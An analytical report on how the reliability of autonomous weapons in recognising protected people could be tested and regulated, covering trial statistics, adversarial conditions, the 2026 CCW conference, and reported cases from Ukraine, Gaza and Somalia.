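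Small tests prove much less than they seem to. The Toyota Camry in the American Automobile Association's tests avoided all five collisions with a mannequin in high-visibility clothing, but a car that failed 45% of the time would still do that in one test out of 20. If Chiron's triage robots had been right about the breathing of all 19 casualties they found, their true error rate could still have been as high as 15%. (For samples this small, 3/n is too rough, so these figures come from the exact equation.)

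A single error raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to roughly 4,700, and two errors raise it to 6,300. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, would have only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Four kinds of protected person, three levels of light, three distances and two levels of cover make 72 combinations, so running 3,000 trials on each would take 216,000 trials. If testers instead spread 3,000 trials evenly, each combination would get about 42, and even if the system made no errors in one combination, its error rate there could still be as high as 7%.

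Testers can run fewer real trials if they assume that performance changes smoothly, so that good results at 50 and 150 metres count as evidence about 100 metres. They can also run millions of trials in simulation. But simulations can be very inaccurate. The clothes that hid 99.6% of simulated wearers from detectors hid only 71% of real ones.

### Frames are not trials

A camera that records 30 frames a second needs only 100 seconds to collect 3,000 frames of one man with his hands up. This is still close to a single trial, because errors on neighbouring frames usually share a cause. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is worth with this formula:

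effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two frames of the same person. With ten people, 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 20 independent trials. If the test found no errors, the true error rate could still be up to 14%. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the 3,000 frames to the equivalent of about 750 independent trials.

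Testers can't measure this correlation from a test with no errors, because they have nothing to compare. The safest approach is to count people rather than frames. By that count, the 9,869 gesture examples that Liu and Szirányi collected from six members of their laboratory are closer to six trials. Even this method can overstate the number of independent trials if the people all wore the same uniforms and stood in the same field on the same afternoon.

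Combat could in principle supply more realistic trials. An army could run the software on unarmed surveillance drones, record whom the software would have attacked, and investigate who those people were. Records of actual strikes are less useful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that when jamming cuts a drone's link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. If an army counted such strikes as successes because nobody reported a mistake, it would be treating missing data as evidence that the software made no errors.

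### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.1% of protected people in each of nine conditions and 20% in the tenth, smoke at dusk. If the test gives all ten equal weight, the average is 2.1%. If fighters learn that smoke at dusk confuses the system and move only then, the army's error rate will be close to 20%. More trials with the same mix of conditions would only make the 2.1% estimate more precise.

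This example doesn't assume that the fighters want anyone else killed. They use the smoke to protect themselves, but residents and wounded comrades are in it too.

The ICRC similarly argues that hacking, spoofing and countermeasures make autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict than in peacetime. It compares them to guided bombs. A commander has to know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser, because an enemy can spoof GPS and block a laser with smoke. The user of an autonomous weapon likewise has to know how its sensors and software react to darkness, weather and deception.

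In worst-case testing, a "red team", a group that plays the opponent, tries to find the conditions that make the system fail most often before the enemy does. The testers then report the error rate under those conditions instead of the average. The team has to be free to adapt its attacks to the system's defences. The adversarial clothing made by Zhang and colleagues, for example, rarely fooled one defended detector until they designed the clothing with that defence in mind.

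Some of the worst results will be due to chance, because the highest of 72 error rates from small samples is usually higher than the true rate for that condition. Testers should therefore repeat the worst condition with new people. If a team searches for serious weaknesses and finds none, a retest can't rule them out, because an enemy with a captured drone and a year to study it may find one that the team couldn't find with its time and budget.

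### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, starting when they study or develop it. Test results would most naturally have legal force in this review, but the article sets no pass mark or test method, and each state reviews its own weapons.

The ICRC argues that a reviewer can approve an autonomous weapon only if people can understand, predict and explain how it works. It also calls for a new review whenever a software change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. This is hard to do if an army retrains its model every month because the enemy keeps changing tactics. The army must either repeat thousands of trials each month or assume that the old model's results still apply to the new one.

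Approving the weapon doesn't settle whether a particular use is lawful. In the ICRC's view, commanders must ensure that every possible strike will comply with IHL, wherever the weapon goes and for as long as it is active. Low error rates don't guarantee this. If 1% of strikes hit protected people and errors are independent, the chance that 100 strikes are all lawful is 37%. At 0.1%, the chance is 90%.

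Read literally, the demand would rule out every weapon, because all weapons sometimes make mistakes. But the ICRC asks commanders to account for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable", and it proposes restrictions on use instead of a lower error rate. It would limit the targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and would allow such weapons only where there are no civilians.

The base-rate arithmetic supports much of this approach, since keeping civilians out of an area can prevent more wrongful engagements than years of work on a classifier. But keeping civilians out doesn't protect soldiers who surrender or are wounded, because they were lawful targets when the weapon was launched. This gap helps explain why the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and restrict all others.

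Landmines are the main precedent cited for banning weapons that target people. In 1996 states agreed to require fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active, but most of them decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines the following year. The comparison is imperfect, because a pressure plate can't tell a soldier from a child, while a classifier often can.

Under the duty to take precautions, no fixed error rate is always low enough, because the acceptable rate depends on what other weapons an army could feasibly use. The ICRC argues that the law may require an army to choose a weapon that lets a human intervene before the strike if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 could therefore be too high when a remotely piloted drone would do better, even if it would be acceptable when nothing better was available.

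### What states decided in November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without banning or restricting autonomous weapons that target people, or starting negotiations on a treaty that would.

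The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the experts have drafted it. The group will meet for ten days each year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's report on the adopted text, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

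*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes an earlier, stronger draft, from about two in the morning, that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the adopted wording does leave open whether the instrument will contain any prohibition.

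The conference endorsed a set of elements that the experts had agreed on in September. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements say that states should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and guard against bias in data and models. The ICRC said the experts had mostly restated general principles of IHL, and listed a ban on weapons that target people among the questions still to settle.

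The United States had argued for a non-binding text, which states could revise as technology changes. It said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly. Russia maintained that IHL already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

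Because the CCW works by consensus, any party can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and 163 states in its disarmament committee voted on 29 October for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. States that want a ban could try to negotiate one outside the CCW, but it would bind only those that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel voted against the October resolution.

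## How do machines compare with human soldiers, and what has happened in war?

Nobody appears to have published a test that puts soldiers and machines through the same encounters and counts the people each would wrongly attack. Soldiers misidentify people, sometimes after watching them for hours, but that doesn't show that a machine would have done better. The best-documented cases of autonomous weapons killing people don't show which is more reliable either, because neither weapon involved is known to have checked whether people were protected or were fighters.

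### How often soldiers misidentify people

Estimates of how much civilian harm comes from misidentification depend on who investigates. In 2021 Azmat Khan of the New York Times published an investigation based on more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military cited misidentification in only 4% of casualty cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In both sets of cases, failure to notice that civilians were present was more common than misidentification.

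The sites were not a random sample, so 17% may be too high for the whole air campaign. But the military's figure is probably too low, because an attacker who mistakes a civilian for a fighter will usually record the death as a fighter's. In Somalia, US Africa Command announced that a strike on 1 April 2018 had killed five "terrorists". It admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon's inquiry found that those involved had followed standard procedures.

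In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, draw on analysis of several thousand incidents of civilian harm. They point out that precision-guided bombs don't protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for targets. They propose using AI to warn soldiers of likely mistakes, for example when new people appear near a target, when a building looks different from the images used to estimate civilian harm, or when a tracker has switched from a threatening vehicle to a civilian one.

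Lewis and Ilachinski apply these ideas to a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. American analysts had followed an aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours and mistaken water containers for explosives. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lewis and Ilachinski conclude that such tools could possibly have helped, though they base this on hindsight rather than a trial. They also say they don't see militaries choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

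None of these figures is an error rate, because they don't include how many people soldiers assessed. If misidentification caused 17 of 100 civilian deaths, soldiers might have made those 17 mistakes while assessing 500 people or 50,000. There is therefore no human figure to compare with a machine's miss rate or false alarm rate.

### Three hostages with a white flag

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The men were shirtless, and one carried a stick with a white cloth on it. According to the Israeli army's inquiry, a soldier felt threatened and opened fire, killing two of them. The third, Yotam Haim, fled into a building and called for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered the troops to stop shooting, but some soldiers did not hear the order over the noise of a tank and killed Haim when he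 came out.

The army's chief of staff said the shooting broke the rules of engagement. But the soldiers had reason to be suspicious, because they expected Hamas to lure them into ambushes. The day before, a drone had filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a nearby building, and the army had taken them for a possible trap.

This is strong evidence that humans can fail at an easy recognition task. A current model could probably have picked out bare torsos and a white cloth at that range, and fear would not have affected it. But an army that expected fake surrenders could have programmed its machine to discount white flags too. The commander noticed the mistake partly because he heard about the Hebrew, which many drones could not have detected because they carry no microphone. The case would count in favour of machines only if they handled many such encounters better than soldiers,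 including those where the white flag is a trick.

### Heller's argument about the idealised soldier

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons hold them up against a soldier who doesn't exist. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, describes this imaginary person as someone who sees the world accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger in check, and reliably acts on what they have concluded. The argument has roughly four steps:

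1. Obeying IHL takes much less human understanding than critics assume.
2. Where it does take understanding, bias, exhaustion, stress and anger badly distort what real soldiers perceive and decide.
3. Compassion does not rescue the comparison. IHL doesn't require it, and negative emotions in combat do more harm than compassion does good.
4. Sensors and AI are improving quickly, so it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers ever will.

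The second step is well supported, and Kabul and Shejaiya are examples. The second step is a good reply to anyone who rejects a machine merely because it makes mistakes, but doesn't establish the fourth step, which is a forecast.

Human error rates alone can't show whether soldiers or machines err less, because the two may fail in different conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly attack 4% of surrendering enemies in clear air and 8% in smoke, while a machine attacks 2% in clear air and 20% in smoke. If 90% of surrenders happen in clear air, the machine is better, with an overall rate of 3.8% against 4.4%. If the enemy makes enough smoke to cut that share to 80%, the soldiers are better, at 4.8% against 5.6%.

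Drones running the same software also share its faults, so they are more likely to make the same mistake at once than soldiers, who differ in eyesight, training and temper. Even if the two had the same average error rate, one unusual uniform or style of stretcher could cause a thousand drones to misidentify people on the same day. But developers can correct all the drones with one update, which they can't do with soldiers.

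Some human failings would also remain if machines took over targeting from soldiers. Heller stresses that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything the way a person does, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. That is a fair answer to those who object to a machine "deciding" to kill, but it also means that human bias remains in the labels and the target profile, even if nobody is angry or afraid at the moment of attack.

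Rapid progress in AI makes Heller's forecast more plausible than it was in 2023. Progress won't recover facts that no sensor recorded, but this limit doesn't by itself favour humans, because soldiers can't see through walls either. Soldiers on the ground can, however, shout, wait for an answer and take prisoners, an advantage that a better model wouldn't remove.

Heller proposes that people certify a weapon's performance instead of controlling its individual attacks. That would make worst-case testing by a red team essential.

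### Wood's argument about where the weapon goes

Nathan Wood, who also co-wrote the argument about powerless soldiers facing tanks in the desert, thinks critics have misread the law. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, so a weapon with poor recognition can still be lawful in the right place. For example, using an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks may be unlawful if civilians are operating bulldozers nearby. The answer depends on how many civilians the user should expect to harm, how important the tanks are, and whether another weapon could destroy the tanks with less risk.

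The same reasoning would let an army send a weapon that can't recognise civilians into an area that has none. As far as civilians are concerned, the argument is strong and fits the arithmetic of base rates, but it relies on the commander being right about who is there. People sometimes stay behind in front-line towns to look after relatives or livestock, and those who hide in cellars are the hardest for surveillance to find. Civilians also have more time to arrive the longer a weapon stays active.

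Fighters who are out of the fight are a bigger problem for the argument, because they are inside the area by definition and the attack creates more of them. Suppose 100 soldiers hold a trench, and a first wave of drones kills 10 and leaves 20 unconscious. A second wave then faces 90 living soldiers, and IHL forbids attacking the 20 who are unconscious (22%), even though no civilians are nearby.

Wood has two replies. On surrender, Wood says machines can reliably recognise the usual signs, but no published battlefield error rate supports "reliably".

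Wood compares how well infantry clearing a trench and a helicopter crew supporting them can recognize the wounded. The infantry can hear screams and look at someone before firing. The crew can't, so the law doesn't require them to notice as much. This difference follows from the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial at Nuremberg, under which judges assess commanders and soldiers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood concludes that a method of attack isn't illegal just because it makes a person's condition hard to determine.

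That is a serious point, since artillery also kills wounded soldiers and few lawyers would ban it. But a gun crew firing at a trench from 20 kilometres away doesn't select the individuals it hits. A drone with a camera may hover above one man and select him, which is closer to what infantry do. Wood also accepts that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacity or attack only enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. Restricting a drone to people who are firing might meet the second condition, but restricting it to a trench doesn't.

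### The test near Bakhmut

A reported Ukrainian test came close to the kind of use Wood describes. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone maker Aero Center, disclosed in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to a front-line area near Bakhmut about two years earlier and switched to a "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", and gives a toll of at least two soldiers.

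The evidence for the deaths is weak. Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that there was apparently no video of the attacks. Drones with human pilots flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The team inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them, but on an active front something else could have done so. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, so the only source for the story is one person from the drone industry.

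If the account is true, the test shows that small drones could find and kill people without an operator. It gives no error rate for distinguishing protected people, because the drones treated everyone in the area as a target, including any medic or surrendering soldier. Nobody has said whether the two dead soldiers were fighting, surrendering or already wounded, and without video, probably nobody knows.

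### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided it without an operator. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the grounds that Ukrainian experts and officials gave for this:

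- The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run vision models.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code showing what kinds of target the software could recognise.

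The evidence of autonomy is much stronger than at Bakhmut because it includes physical wreckage. But the investigators came from the side under attack, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two drones other than the one that killed the three people.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a petrol station they had chosen, where it was to pick its final target itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

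The drone probably didn't mistake the three for soldiers, since as far as anyone has reported, it wasn't classifying people. The deaths bear on how objects are chosen as targets and on collateral harm, including whether the station was a lawful target and whether the planners considered who might be standing there. They also show how a navigation failure can kill people even if the recognition software works.

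One of the tools Lewis and Ilachinski propose is an alert when people appear near the target. In its usual form, it would not have helped, because the drone had no link to anyone who could receive it. The software would have had to break off the attack itself, and no such function appears in the published accounts.

More cases may follow. Meduza reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country was testing AI that selects its own targets in Crimea. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August.

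### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a US military programme that has used computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone video since 2017. Humans use its output to decide whether to attack, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. Its record can still show whether machine perception makes human targeting safer.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival there in December 2017. The date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

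| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike for about 19. This matters to the comparison with soldiers because a tool that made each attack somewhat safer could still increase total deaths by helping an army attack more often. Finding more targets faster was one of Maven's aims.

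The higher rate might be due to chance. If "more than 1 in 5" means 31 of the 153 strikes, a gap as large as the one in the table would appear about one time in four even if the true rate had not changed.

A change in the rules is another possible explanation. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules therefore covered only the last nine months of the earlier period but all of the later one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The Intercept (2025) notes that counts of civilian casualties also rose in other US war zones, including Afghanistan and Yemen, after Trump relaxed the targeting principles. This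 suggests that policy was at least part of the cause.

The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The new analysis presumably includes deaths from some reports that the older count left out. If it used the same standard for both periods, the comparison between them still works, but the absolute numbers are less certain than they look.

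Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but there is no good evidence that it increased harm either. To find out, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that didn't, and the military keeps secret which strikes used it. Palantir, the company behind the current Maven software, calls its technology critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali data don't support that claim.

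Bot Mutiny cites Manson's finding that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali footage. The figures also don't show how accurate current models are.

In a Syrian case, a correct detection may have led to a wrongful attack. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results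 of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, people wrongly judged the men inside to be a threat. If a less sensitive detector had missed the vehicle, the men might not have been attacked.

The United States has acknowledged a civilian death in one strike that reporters link to Maven. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, after which the military confirmed that it had killed Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether a model or an analyst misidentified something, or whether the target was correctly identified and he was too close to it.

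### What no party publishes

Governments publish some figures on civilian deaths. In its report on 2025, the US Department of Defense accepted that two attacks in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But Zahn finds in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims from that year. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimates 91 to 167.

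Some of these records are getting worse. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

Even complete casualty figures would not be enough to compare machines with soldiers. That would take several kinds of data that no party to a conflict appears to publish:

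- which attacks used AI, and whether it found the target, classified it or only guided the weapon;
- how many people the system or the soldiers assessed, including those they correctly left alone;
- whether each civilian died because someone misidentified them, failed to notice them or accepted the risk to them;
- how many fighters died while surrendering, wounded or unconscious.

The last gap is the hardest for outsiders to fill because monitoring groups count civilians. A soldier shot with his hands up normally appears in the statistics as an enemy killed, if he appears at all, so readers can't tell from civilian casualty figures whether an army is killing people who have surrendered.

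Armies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since error rates for smoke, darkness or particular clothing would help an enemy choose how to fight. But an army could publish yearly totals of how many people its systems flagged, how many of those it attacked, and how many later turned out to be protected. These totals would give away much less because they wouldn't show the conditions in which the software fails.
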